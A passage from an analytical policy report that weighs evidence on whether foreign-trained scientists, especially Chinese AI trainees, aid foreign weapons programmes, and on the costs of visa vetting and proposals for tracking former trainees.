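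This is good evidence that someone who worked in Norway also worked for a Chinese missile centre, but it does not show that Norway improved Chinese missiles. Hu's thesis supervisor was a Chinese general who specialised in missile control, so he already had access to expert teaching at home.

Joske reports that specialists at the defence university advised students to choose foreign groups whose research matched their work in China. A Chinese education ministry publication predicted that training at Cambridge would greatly strengthen the country in areas such as precision navigation. These statements show that the senders expected to benefit, though officials defending a costly programme have reason to promise a lot. Joske's subjects already belonged to the military before they left, so he learned little about how often civilian students move into military work, which is the main worry about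 ordinary AI trainees.

*CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the Republican staff of two US House committees, identified more than 8,800 publications that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. In more than 2,000 of them, a Chinese co-author was directly affiliated with China's defence research and industrial base. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a follow-up from the House committee on China in September 2025, found about 1,400 such papers over the previous two years and reported that more than half involved defence-linked organisations.

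A joint paper shows that people worked together, but not that one trained the other. The Chinese co-author may be a senior professor in Beijing who contributed the harder mathematics. A defence-linked university also employs people who do no defence work. *CCP on the Quad* goes further, with six case studies of American-funded researchers whose expertise, it argues, helped China in fields such as AI and lasers. The staff chose those cases because they illustrated the problem, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

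Procurement records give more direct evidence of military use. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET studied 343 AI contracts from Chinese military purchasing records. These records can show what a unit bought and from which company, but they do not normally name the engineers who built it, let alone their former supervisors. A researcher therefore has to match the supplier's staff to CVs and papers, which can introduce all the errors already described. The most sensitive purchases may never appear in public records.

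### The Los Alamos returnees

The most ambitious attempt to link training to particular weapons is Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022). Strider, an American company that sells intelligence about such risks, searched public sources for scientists who had moved to China after working at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear warheads. It found 162 who moved between 1987 and 2021, of whom 15 had been permanent staff, 98 postdoctoral researchers and 49 visiting scholars. Strider said it was not accusing any of them of breaking the law.

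At least 13 of the 162 (8 per cent) had worked for defence organisations or on research those organisations sponsored, and at least seven had ties to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops and makes China's nuclear weapons. The real share is probably higher, since secret work leaves few public traces. Strider also reports that information about the Thousand Talents Program, China's best-known scheme for recruiting scientists from abroad, began to disappear from Chinese sources in October 2018. An apparent fall in recruitment after 2017 may therefore partly reflect the missing records.

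The strongest case is that of He Duanwei, a materials scientist who was a postdoctoral researcher at Los Alamos from 2000 to 2003 and perhaps until 2005. His sponsor there, Zhao Yusheng, led a project in 2004 and 2005 on very hard tips for warheads that penetrate deep underground. He Duanwei returned to China in 2006 and filed a national defence patent for a penetrating warhead a year later. Strider Technologies concluded that he "likely leveraged or replicated" research from Los Alamos.

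The subject, the people and the timing all fit, so some contribution is plausible, but its size is hard to estimate. Zhao's warhead project may have begun after He's post ended. China normally keeps the text of national defence patents secret, so outsiders cannot compare the invention in detail with the work at Los Alamos. China also already had a national laboratory for superhard materials at Jilin University. An investigator would have to know how close people there were to the same design in 2006 to estimate how many months were saved.

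Longer careers make it even harder to trace military work to earlier training. Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence, spent the 1990s at Los Alamos, then taught at Johns Hopkins University and returned to China in 2005. He later directed a laboratory in Beijing that contributed to China's hypersonic programme. His scientific skill presumably helped, but so did his talent for recruitment. As president of a university in Shenzhen, he hired several other former Los Alamos scientists. The submarine-noise specialist He Guowei had been a researcher in Beijing before he held posts in France, at Los Alamos and at a NASA centre. Even if his foreign experience was decisive, nobody could easily tell which host provided the decisive part.

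Strider began with a 2017 newspaper article about Los Alamos scientists who had returned to work on Chinese weapons. A search that starts with known weapons scientists will find striking careers, because many of the best Chinese physicists of that generation spent time in America. Researchers would also need to know how many Chinese scientists at Los Alamos never did military work to estimate how likely a trainee is to do it. To judge how much foreign training helped, they would need to compare Chinese weapons teams that had foreign-trained members with similar teams that had none.

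Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang made roughly this kind of comparison for open science in a 2023 paper in *Science*. They reported that young scientists who returned under a Chinese talent programme later published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, and attributed the gain mainly to larger teams and better funding. Both groups had trained abroad, so the comparison measures the effect of going home, not of the training. But it shows that someone could easily credit a foreign laboratory for work that China funded.

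CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* also challenges the assumption that China gains greatly whenever a scientist comes home. Some scientists are more productive abroad and can help Chinese science from there.

| Study | What it covers | Trained abroad? | Later military work? | Did the training make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zegart and Johnston | 201 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations | Yes for some, with errors over names | Not examined | Not measured |
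| Joske | An estimated 2,500 military scientists | Yes | Yes, but they were in the military already | Only the senders' own claims |
| *CCP on the Quad* | More than 8,800 joint papers | Shows collaboration, not training | Some co-authors had defence employers | Six hand-picked cases |
| Strider Technologies | 162 returnees from Los Alamos | Yes | At least 13 | Plausible in one case, size unknown |

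### Tacit knowledge in weapons work

Historians and sociologists have started from weapons programmes and asked how much they depend on experienced people. If written instructions were enough, a trainee would bring home little that a programme could not get from published or stolen documents. One well-placed trainee could matter more to a programme that needs more tacit knowledge.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers' computer models did not capture everything that happens in an explosion, so designers had to judge whether a small change to a tested design would matter. Newcomers learned to do this over years of work with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation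 stopped designing and testing weapons, its successors would have to reinvent part of the craft, even if they had the documents.

There is some historical support for the view that missing know-how slows weapons programs. Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own version until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos during the war, yet it took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947. But both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of the time.

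An American experiment, however, suggests that able people can replace a good deal of expert teaching if they have enough time. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. In about three years they produced a design that experts considered workable. They did not have to build the bomb, and many of the practical problems would have appeared at that stage.

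Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusion about biological weapons is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes. Staff at the Soviet Union's new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had an older military site's written procedures, but still needed experienced people from other plants and several years of work before production succeeded. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and university-trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon.

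She also stresses the organisation people work in. Scientists pass on know-how when they can talk freely, stay in the same team and admit mistakes. Secret programmes often divide staff into groups that are not allowed to discuss their work with each other, and frightened managers hide failures. A well-trained returnee may achieve little in such a place. The same training can therefore make a large difference in one laboratory and none in another, and its effect cannot be judged from a CV.

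### Rihab Taha and Iraq's biological weapons

Rihab Taha, who became a leading figure in Iraq's biological weapons programme, finished a doctorate on plant toxins at the University of East Anglia in Norwich, England, in 1984. She then returned to Iraq, joined the weapons programme as it restarted in the mid-1980s and later ran its main production site, al-Hakam. Iraq eventually declared that it had made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax, and had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads.

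She undoubtedly trained abroad and did military work. United Nations inspectors uncovered that work through materials, as in the nuclear field, rather than by following British graduates. They found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient on which bacteria feed, than its hospitals could use, and that it could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The next month, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, it admitted that it had put them into weapons.

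It is much less clear how much Taha's doctorate contributed. It must have taught her to plan experiments and handle biological toxins, and it probably helped her get the job, but a thesis on plant toxins would not have taught her to grow anthrax in thousands of litres. Iraq also had other microbiologists, including Nassir al-Hindawi, an older scientist who had studied in the United States and pressed for the programme. Iraq bought anthrax strains from a commercial supplier in America. If Norwich had turned Taha away, Iraq would probably have appointed someone else, perhaps after a delay of months, and nobody has shown that the programme would have failed.

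The weapons were crude, and many would have destroyed much of the agent on impact or spread it badly. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that training individuals well does not by itself make a programme capable.

Vetting would also have been difficult, because when Taha began her doctorate around 1980, Iraq had closed an earlier biological programme and had not yet started the new one. An official would have seen a student of plant disease from an agricultural country, and she may not have known herself what she would later do.

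Khan's stay in the Netherlands is a much clearer case of foreign experience aiding a later military use, but it is poor evidence of what lawful teaching contributes, because he also took his employer's secrets.

### Does the evidence carry over to machine learning?

Machine-learning engineers also learn judgement from colleagues, but they can practise far more easily than weapons designers could. A student with one chip can run several small experiments in a day, while few nuclear designers saw many full tests of their own work. The student can also read code that has worked for others. Staff at the Stepnogorsk anthrax plant had only a written procedure and different equipment, and they took years to rebuild the know-how. A good machine-learning team may rebuild comparable know-how in weeks or months, at least on small models.

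The Wuhan fellow can adapt a model with open weights, so the army does not depend on her for the hardest step, training a large model from scratch. Her time abroad may still help her adapt and test the model properly.

Students in China also have more people to learn from at home, including some who also studied there. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), the United States and China both now have several organisations close to the frontier of AI. Allen looked up 13 advisers who had taught or worked with members of his DeepSeek sample, and eight had taken all their degrees in China.

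DeepSeek's account of training its V3 model suggests that the practical know-how for large training runs is available in China. The abstract, which Zegart and Johnston reprint, reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours and that the engineers never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Companies have reason to make their work look smooth, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the people who kept the run stable had trained abroad. But the team was mostly trained in China, and it evidently knew enough to finish a very large run.

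AI skills also go out of date. Suppose a fellow at an American company learns a technique nine months before a rival company publishes it. She goes home three months after learning it and needs another four to find a job, get access to chips and make the technique work. Her new employer then has the technique at most two months before it could have read about it in a paper. By contrast, the basic physics of a nuclear weapon has changed little since 1945, so a designer's knowledge can stay useful for decades.

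Some of what trainees learn, such as the habit of testing a detector on blurred and half-hidden objects, will stay useful whatever type of network comes next. Good Chinese universities teach such habits too, so a trainee's advantage from training abroad depends on how good her teachers at home would have been.

The tacit-knowledge argument is strongest for the largest training runs, because few companies can afford to practise at that scale. Someone who has seen a run on tens of thousands of chips go wrong may recognise the same fault elsewhere and save a team a month of computing. If only a few people in her country have that experience, her employer cannot replace her in three months.

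But a vehicle detector does not need a training run of that size. An engineer with such rare experience is more likely to join or start a commercial company that builds general models, as Yang Zhilin did when he founded Moonshot. If the army later downloads and adapts one of the company's models, the engineer may never know, and an investigator would have to separate the engineer's contribution from those of everyone else who worked on the model.

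## Do the controls reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

A control on foreign trainees succeeds if it prevents or delays a foreign military from gaining some capability, and if that benefit outweighs the talent and research the host country loses. Governments don't publish estimates of the delay. At most they publish how many people they refused, which can change for reasons unrelated to security. Careless officials refuse more people, for example, and a well-known check may lead to fewer refusals because the people it targets apply elsewhere.

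### What a refusal rate leaves out

Britain's ATAS scheme now refuses about 3 per cent of applicants. That rate could be too high or too low, as two hypothetical cases show. In both, 35,000 people apply, about 3 per cent are refused, and the check catches 70 per cent of those who would later serve a weapons programme. In the first case, there are 100 such people and the check wrongly flags 2.8 per cent of everyone else. In the second, there are 1,000 and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

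| | 100 future weapons workers | 1,000 future weapons workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 70 | 700 |
| Mistaken refusals | 977 | 340 |
| Total refusals | 1,047 (3%) | 1,040 (3%) |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 7% | 67% |
| Future weapons workers admitted | 30 | 300 |

The first scheme refuses about 14 harmless people for each dangerous one, so it should probably refuse fewer people. The second scheme is usually right when it refuses someone, but it admits ten times as many future weapons workers as the first, so it should perhaps refuse more.

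The table also counts every correct refusal as a success. If 50 of the 70 people in the first case found equally good training in another country, the 1,047 refusals would have hindered only 20 of them.

A government could measure how often its refusals are mistaken by admitting a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and following their careers, but none would want to take that risk. A safer test would be to give the same files to two separate teams and count how often they disagree. Frequent disagreement would show that the decisions were unreliable, but the teams could also agree and both be wrong.

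### Evidence of a benefit

The most concrete official claims are about people who left the country. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in July 2022 that more than 50 students linked to the Chinese army had left Britain after the government tightened ATAS. John Demers, then head of the US Justice Department's national security division, said in December 2020 that more than 1,000 researchers tied to the Chinese military had left America after a series of arrests that summer.

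If the ties were real, some of these people lost training they would otherwise have received. But neither official published the evidence about individuals or said how much training each person had completed.

Official threat assessments are hard to check for a similar reason. Proclamation 10043 rests on the claim that Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdocs, as "non-traditional collectors" of sensitive technology. *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, repeats the claim and calls for much tighter visa rules. The intelligence behind the claim may be good, but the public cannot see how many students it concerns, or how many of them did more than learn what their supervisors taught them.

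From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and technology transfer. Simon cites an MIT Technology Review count of 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property, and by 2021 about a third of all the cases had produced convictions. These figures are weak support for the idea that Chinese researchers were stealing on a large scale. They provide almost no evidence about the risk from lawful training, because it isn't prosecuted.

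*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024; working paper, revised May 2025) indirectly tests whether losing contact with America slows Chinese science. It compares researchers in China who had mostly drawn on American work with similar researchers who had mostly drawn on British work, before and after US-China relations worsened in 2016. Scientists in China began to cite American research less, especially recent and highly cited papers. Yet the researchers who had relied on American work published about as much as before.

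That is some evidence against a large benefit, at least by 2019, when the data end. But the comparison counts papers by established scientists, so it would not show whether a missile laboratory had failed to hire a well-trained engineer.

American universities could not supply the missing information from their own records. Officials at the six universities the House committee investigated said they relied on the State Department's visa decision to judge security risks. The University of Maryland told the committee that its records do not show which laboratory a student works in.

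### What delays cost applicants

ATAS has become faster. A minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that 670 of the 33,945 applications received between 1 January and 13 November 2025, or about 2 per cent, took more than 30 working days. The true share is probably slightly higher, because applications made after early October could not yet have taken that long. Excluding those applications, estimated at the scheme's usual rate of about 750 a week, raises the share to about 2.3 per cent. The minister did not give the longest wait, which the MP had asked for.

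The worst documented delays were in 2022. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022) reported that many applicants waited more than three months and some more than six. One research-intensive university still had 89 students waiting in mid-October, after term had begun. An Indian engineer could not start a job at Northumbria University in September because he had still not heard back more than 80 days after applying. Applications had risen after the pandemic, and the Foreign Office had moved staff to help Ukrainian refugees.

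A three-month wait can delay a student by much longer, because scholarships often have fixed starting dates and someone who has turned down other offers may have to wait until the next autumn. Ian Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, let his students postpone their start until January but warned them that they might lose their funding.

Horrocks also complained that students needed a certificate for computer science but not for statistics. Machine learning belongs to both subjects, so two students with nearly the same thesis could face different rules if they applied to different departments. The certificate would then delay one of them with little gain in security.

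### Fewer students in America

Chinese enrolment in the United States fell by 4.2 per cent in 2023–24 to 277,000, the lowest in a decade, according to Caixin Global's *Degrees of Uncertainty Make Chinese Students Rethink the Benefits* (2025). Simon's figures imply about 266,000 the following year, more than a quarter below the 2019 peak. The pandemic explains part of the fall, and a weak American job market for foreign graduates may explain another part.

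The decline has since spread well beyond China, particularly among graduate students. Poets&Quants' *Open Doors Report* (2025), an article on the main annual survey of foreign students, says new graduate enrolment from all countries fell 15 per cent in 2024–25, while new undergraduate enrolment rose 5 per cent. In autumn 2025 the number of new foreign students fell 17 per cent. NAFSA, an association for international education, calculated that the government issued 22 per cent fewer F-1 student visas in May 2025 than a year earlier. Officials stopped scheduling new visa interviews that month, so the fall does not measure the effect of security vetting.

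To separate political tension from other causes, Flynn and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected group over the same period. They collected 129,223 public CVs of people who began doctorates in science and related fields between 2008 and 2019. They used names to identify ethnically Chinese students and compared them with everyone else, before and after 2016. They also accounted for each student's field, starting year and country of previous study.

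The chance that an ethnically Chinese student enrolled in the United States fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. Since 24 per cent of students in the sample enrolled there, this is a fall of about 15 per cent. Among ethnically Chinese students from the highest-ranked universities, the fall was 5.7 points. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2016, which makes it more likely that something new caused the gap.

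Allowing for a student's previous country removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, but not of other changes that affected China alone after 2016, such as better jobs or universities at home. Flynn and colleagues checked for one sign of such changes and found no rise in enrolment at Chinese universities. The CVs also over-represent people who publish a lot, so the result may not apply to all students.

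Their estimate of the total loss is rougher. They calculate that the tensions kept 5,760 Chinese nationals from starting American doctorates between 2016 and 2019. But they assume that about 6,900 started each year beforehand, and a 15 per cent fall in each of the four years would total only about 4,100.

Formal controls probably caused little of the decline, which began before the main restrictions. Earlier research had also found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students. The decline was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states, although visa law is the same nationwide. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students stayed away mainly because they expected hostility. Such fear is a poor way to screen people, because it deters those with good alternatives and has no particular effect on those sent by a weapons programme.

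Proclamation 10043 came later, and nobody seems to have isolated its effect. One way to do this would be to compare graduates of the Chinese universities it covers with graduates of similar universities it doesn't, but the list of covered universities is secret, and the order took effect just as the pandemic closed consulates. Zwetsloot and colleagues' estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 blocked students a year measures the order's reach, but not how many of those students gave up research or studied somewhere else.

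Controls could have one offsetting benefit, which is more room for American students. The House committee argues that every funded place for a Chinese student is potentially a place denied to an American, and reports that one university paid 402 Chinese graduate students from federal grants or contracts. For master's degrees, a study of China's college boom suggests the opposite, using Chinese admissions records from 1999 to 2011 linked with American data on foreign students. Stanford SCCEI's *How China’s College Boom Expanded Graduate Programs, Enrollment, and Employment for Americans* reports that for every 100 extra graduates in China, about 3.6 went on to graduate study in America. Higher Ed Dive reports that each additional Chinese master's student led to about 0.26 more American ones. Universities evidently used the fees to expand. They usually fund doctoral students instead of charging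 them, so the committee could still be right about doctoral places.

### Lost research and departures

The same tensions also affected people already in America. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job in the United States. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the country fell by 8 to 11 per cent relative to that of similar colleagues, and they became 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. The effects extended to people with no professional ties to China, including some who were probably born in America.

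Other evidence suggests that many scientists considered leaving. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and found widespread fear that led people to think about emigrating or to stop applying for federal grants. It also traced authors' addresses on 2.3 million papers and found a steady increase in moves from America to China. Simon cites Stanford research that estimated departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75 per cent after 2018, with two-thirds of them going to China. Neither count distinguishes scientists who left because they feared investigators from those who were drawn by better-funded Chinese laboratories.

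A host country also loses the future work of the people it refuses. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked American doctoral theses from 1980 to 2019 to later papers and patents. Only about 25 per cent of the graduates who stayed active in research had left the United States within 15 years, and in AI the share was between 20 and 30 per cent. These figures cover both American and foreign graduates, and the rate among foreigners alone is higher.

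Those who left remained useful to American industry. American patent owners accounted for about 70 per cent of patent citations to papers written before the move and 50 per cent of citations to papers written after it. The share from the new country rose from about 2 per cent to 10 per cent. Patent citations are a reasonable sign of who uses published science commercially, but a poor guide to military use. The sample also includes only people with at least five papers, so it misses engineers who go straight from a doctorate to a secret laboratory.

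Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) estimate that if American universities produced a third fewer foreign graduates in science and engineering for years, the country's highly skilled technical workforce would shrink by more than 6 per cent, and its doctoral-level part by more than 11 per cent. That scenario concerns the combined effect of many immigration policies, and a check that refused only a few hundred applicants a year would do far less damage.

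### Where refused students go

Refusing a student a visa protects little if the student learns the same things elsewhere. South China Morning Post's *As Chinese students forgo US university degrees* describes a student named Wang at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which the United States put on a sanctions list in 2020. He still wanted to study in America but thought he could not get a visa, so in 2022 he went to Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and American refusal counts do not include him.

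Flynn and colleagues found that as ethnically Chinese students became less likely to start doctorates in America, they became 2.2 percentage points more likely to start them in other English-speaking countries, a rise equal to more than 60 per cent of the American decline. Asian universities are also gaining students. Caixin Global's *Global Student Flows Are Changing as Chinese Families Seek Better Value* (2025) reports that Hong Kong approved 62,000 student visas in 2023, about 50 per cent more than in 2019. It also describes a student who had offers from several leading American universities but chose Singapore because of visa worries.

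Supporters of controls can reply that pushing students into second-best training still slows a weapons programme. A refused student may lose a year before starting elsewhere, and she loses contact with people at the frontier, such as an adviser who hears about results before publication or classmates who later join leading laboratories. In AI, this contact matters most for very large training runs. The drop in Chinese citations of recent American research is consistent with weaker contact, although some researchers may have preferred not to cite Americans.

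But refusal can also increase the skills available to the home country, because most Chinese students who earn American doctorates stay in America. Suppose that 17 of every 100 would go home, which is close to the share of recent graduates who had left by 2023, and that if America refused all 100, they would train elsewhere and 70 would end up working in China. Refusal would then reduce the skills China gains only if the alternative training were worth less than about a quarter as much as an American doctorate (17 divided by 70). Training in Sweden, Singapore or the better Chinese universities is surely worth more than that.

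The result is different for an army engineer on paid leave who will go home whatever happens. Refusing him helps if his next-best training is even slightly worse. A firm commitment to return therefore matters far more than nationality, and officials need some idea of who would stay. The figure of 70 is invented, and a few exceptional returnees could outweigh many ordinary ones, but the benefits of a broad refusal would have to outweigh the loss of the many people who would otherwise have emigrated.

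The United States once pushed out a foreign scientist it had trained in dual-use skills. Qian Xuesen studied at MIT and the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year, officials withdrew his security clearance because they suspected him of communism. They restricted his movements for five years, then let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme. The American government had worried that his knowledge would help China, and its treatment of him contributed to that outcome.

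If several host countries refused the same people, those people would find it harder to train elsewhere. Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have adopted or drafted checks, but these cover different subjects and apply different tests. Even if the three countries agreed on every refusal, a student could still train in Hong Kong or Beijing. Joint refusals would therefore be most useful for the few skills that Chinese institutions cannot yet teach well.

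### Openness or restriction

Simon, writing for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that the United States gains more than China from training Chinese students because it keeps most of them and is good at turning their research into products. He thinks broad restrictions weaken American laboratories and give China stronger reasons to build its own. He also argues that they make Chinese research harder for Americans to follow, because work moves out of international journals and conferences.

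His alternative, which he calls "smart openness", would keep teaching and basic research open by default. The government would screen individual projects in sensitive areas and cover universities' compliance costs. Nationality could be one factor in the assessment but would not decide it.

The stay rates and the patent evidence support the first part of Simon's argument. His prediction about Chinese self-reliance is plausible but harder to show, because China was investing heavily in its universities long before the restrictions. The benefit the United States gets from other foreign graduates also doesn't make it safe to train someone sent by a missile institute.

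Project screening could keep that person out of sensitive work, which for Simon includes "military-relevant AI applications". It would not stop anyone from learning the same general skills on a civilian project such as flood detection. Simon's approach allows some students to leave with those skills in return for the benefit of having others stay.

The House Select Committee on the CCP does not accept that calling a project fundamental research protects what a foreign researcher can learn from it before publication. Its best argument is that a foreign researcher in an open group can see raw data, join experiments and learn early which ideas are working. This fairly describes how people acquire practical know-how in machine learning.

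The committee also cites the precedent of a 1950 agreement under which China sent tens of thousands of students, scientists and technicians to the Soviet Union for training. Within about a decade the two countries were enemies. Many of the returnees later became central to the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

The Soviet training is stronger evidence than a list of suspicious affiliations, because China did explode a nuclear bomb in 1964, four years after the Soviet advisers had left. But Moscow had also supplied advice, designs and equipment, including help with a uranium-enrichment plant, so nobody can say how much the training alone contributed. The Chinese state had also chosen the students and employed them when they returned, so the closest modern equivalent is a student funded by the China Scholarship Council, who must normally go back for at least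 two years. The committee wants to bar everyone with such a scholarship. That is easier to defend than a ban on all Chinese students, although the requirement to return doesn't oblige anyone to work for the Chinese army.

Its other proposals are much broader. One would refuse people affiliated with any of the 58 universities that China's defence-industry agency helps to run, including Peking and Tsinghua. As evidence, it reports that all six of the American universities it examined had students from China's top military and defence research universities, but the committee did not track how many of those students later did military work. A spokesperson for one critic said that Democratic members had no part in the investigation, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Congressional report cites Purdue in push for tighter limits on Chinese students*.

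The committee's proposal to limit Optional Practical Training could work against its own aim. Excluding Chinese graduates in sensitive fields would keep them from learning a company's methods, which helps if they intend to go home. But they would already have had years of university training, and many who hoped to stay would have to take that training back to China.

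## What follow-up has been proposed for AI trainees, and could it work?

There is no public evidence that any government runs a system for tracking foreign AI trainees after they leave. The Washington Times (2019) reported that American officials privately called it difficult, if not impossible, to track individual students who gained a particular insight and took it home. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten tools that the American government could use to influence AI under existing law, from research funding to secrecy orders on patents. The list, which was not presented as complete, did not include follow-up of trainees.

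The nearest proposals either cover other people, such as a country's own experts, or stop when the trainee leaves.

### What has been proposed

ASPI's *Critical Technology Tracker* (2023) proposes that governments consider "narrow limits on the movements of researchers" with expertise in certain critical technologies. It gives the example of a country's own top researchers going to lead a cyber, nuclear or defence programme in Russia, China or Iran, and cites as a precedent the American rule on citizens who work for Chinese chip companies. A government would have to identify a serious security risk, name the countries and research areas concerned, and restrict people as little as possible. These safeguards are sensible, but the proposal relies on powers that a state has mainly over its own people, so it would be hard to apply to a Chinese fellow who has already gone home from Melbourne to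 Wuhan.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. The commission's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommends special visa reviews for graduate students and researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence institutions, and an entry ban for anyone who deliberately hides such a tie. It also proposes a public database of institutions with a history of improper technology transfer, standard disclosure forms for research grants, a centre to advise universities, and yearly meetings with allies. It would require people who recruit Americans for foreign talent programmes to register as foreign agents.

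The government has put some of the commission's proposals in place, though often through measures that others had already started. In January 2021, before the commission reported, presidential memorandum NSPM-33 ordered agencies to standardise what grant applicants disclose, and agencies now have common forms. Congress called for a research-security centre in 2022, and the National Science Foundation funded one in 2024. Since 2023 the Pentagon has published a list of foreign institutions of concern under a separate defence law, but the list is narrower than the commission's proposed database. Proclamation 10043 already went further than a special visa review, because it bars many of the same people outright, and an older immigration law already barred applicants who lie about a material fact. Congress does not appear to have adopted the registration rule for recruiters.

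None of these measures covers a trainee's later career. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the disclosure rules protect the government's money but not the research. An agency can refuse to fund someone with ties to a foreign army, but a disclosure form has no effect on where ideas spread afterwards.

In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed that universities report regularly on the affiliations, funding and research roles of students from "foreign adversary" countries. This would give officials a record of what each student had worked on, which some universities cannot currently provide, but the reporting would end when the student left.

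Recent agreements on AI cooperation do not deal with later careers either. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, a technology deal with Britain from September 2025, the two governments intend to exchange staff between their AI institutes and share information about threats to research. The deal is not legally binding and sets no conditions on what the staff do with their skills afterwards. Such close allies may see no need for such conditions. Similar deals followed with Japan and South Korea, announced in the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), and with Sweden in 2026.

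The closest thing to a tracking plan is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It aims to stop anyone from doing banned research on more capable AI, whether or not the research has a military use. Governments would build relationships with researchers who work close to the banned areas, and could interview them about their activities and offer whistleblowers asylum and money. A related paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), identifies high-risk researchers by factors such as their expertise, resources and how closely their lawful work resembles banned research.

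A treaty would get round the limits on a host country's jurisdiction because each member could act on its own territory, but China would have to join. The draft treaty also covers a fairly small group, as it puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. An analyst who spent half a day on each person could review about 450 people a year, so 11 analysts could cover them all in a year. Arnold and colleagues once estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people with AI skills entered Optional Practical Training each year. Reviewing ten years of entrants at the same pace would take 220 to 330 analysts. An engineer who adapts a published model to find armoured vehicles would probably be in only the larger group.

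### Reports, promises and assurances

A follow-up measure needs legal authority, something officials can observe, and a sanction for breaches. It should also place little burden on honest trainees. Three possible measures, all taken from other fields, depend on what trainees or their institutions say. None has a prominent proponent for AI.

Yearly reports from former trainees would resemble the IAEA's contact system for nuclear fellows, which relied on people to update their own details. A host could make reporting a condition of a fellowship and refuse later grants or visas to people who stopped. But a missing report would be weak evidence of military work. If 100 of 10,000 former trainees did military work and ignored a questionnaire, and 80 per cent of the others replied, only about 5 per cent of the 2,080 people who didn't reply would be doing military work.

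A signed undertaking could draw on the written assurances that American export rules require for some technology. Nobody could check a promise never to contribute to military use, and a fellow might break it unknowingly, for example by publishing a flood detector that an army later adapts. A promise not to work for the organisations on an attached list would be much easier to check, at least when those organisations name their staff.

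Even then, the host could do little more than refuse a visa or end its relationship with the person. The trainee may also come under pressure at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, so someone could sign in good faith and later receive an order that conflicts with the promise. The undertaking might still be useful as a warning, because trainees would know in advance which jobs could lead to a visa refusal later.

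An assurance from the home institution would have more force, because an institute that sends ten fellows a year could lose those places. The IAEA already gets a promise of peaceful use from each state it helps. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government blocks checks on goods, American export officials can put the company concerned on a list of unverified buyers after 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60. A host could similarly stop taking fellows from an institute that refused to answer questions about earlier ones.

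Fellows change jobs after they return home, and the university that sent them may have no say in it. If a university in Wuhan sends a fellow to Pittsburgh and she joins an army laboratory two years after her return, stopping the exchange could punish later applicants for a decision that neither they nor the university made. Where the home government runs the military programme, its assurance is worth little without inspections.

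### Watching publications and sharing refusals

Monitoring publications needs no cooperation from the trainee. ASPI wants the Five Eyes intelligence partners and Japan to build a joint centre on Chinese technology that would start with open sources. The Cipher Brief's *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage*, a column, proposes software that would continuously scan papers, funding applications and partnerships for risks. Both could cover former trainees, although neither is mainly about them. INSS's *Brain Scanning*, from the US National Defense University, is more relevant because it is about assessing the emigration of scientists from the United States and discusses researchers who return to China.

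This method can pick up a new employer, a change of topic or a co-author from a missile institute. It shows little about people who stop publishing, most of whom have probably just joined companies. Software can also easily attribute one person's career to another, as the name confusions in the DeepSeek study show. Military Times reported that veteran intelligence officials and academics want humans to make the final judgement when the Pentagon uses software to screen researchers. Human judgement matters even more for former trainees abroad, who may never learn why a consulate refused them a visa.

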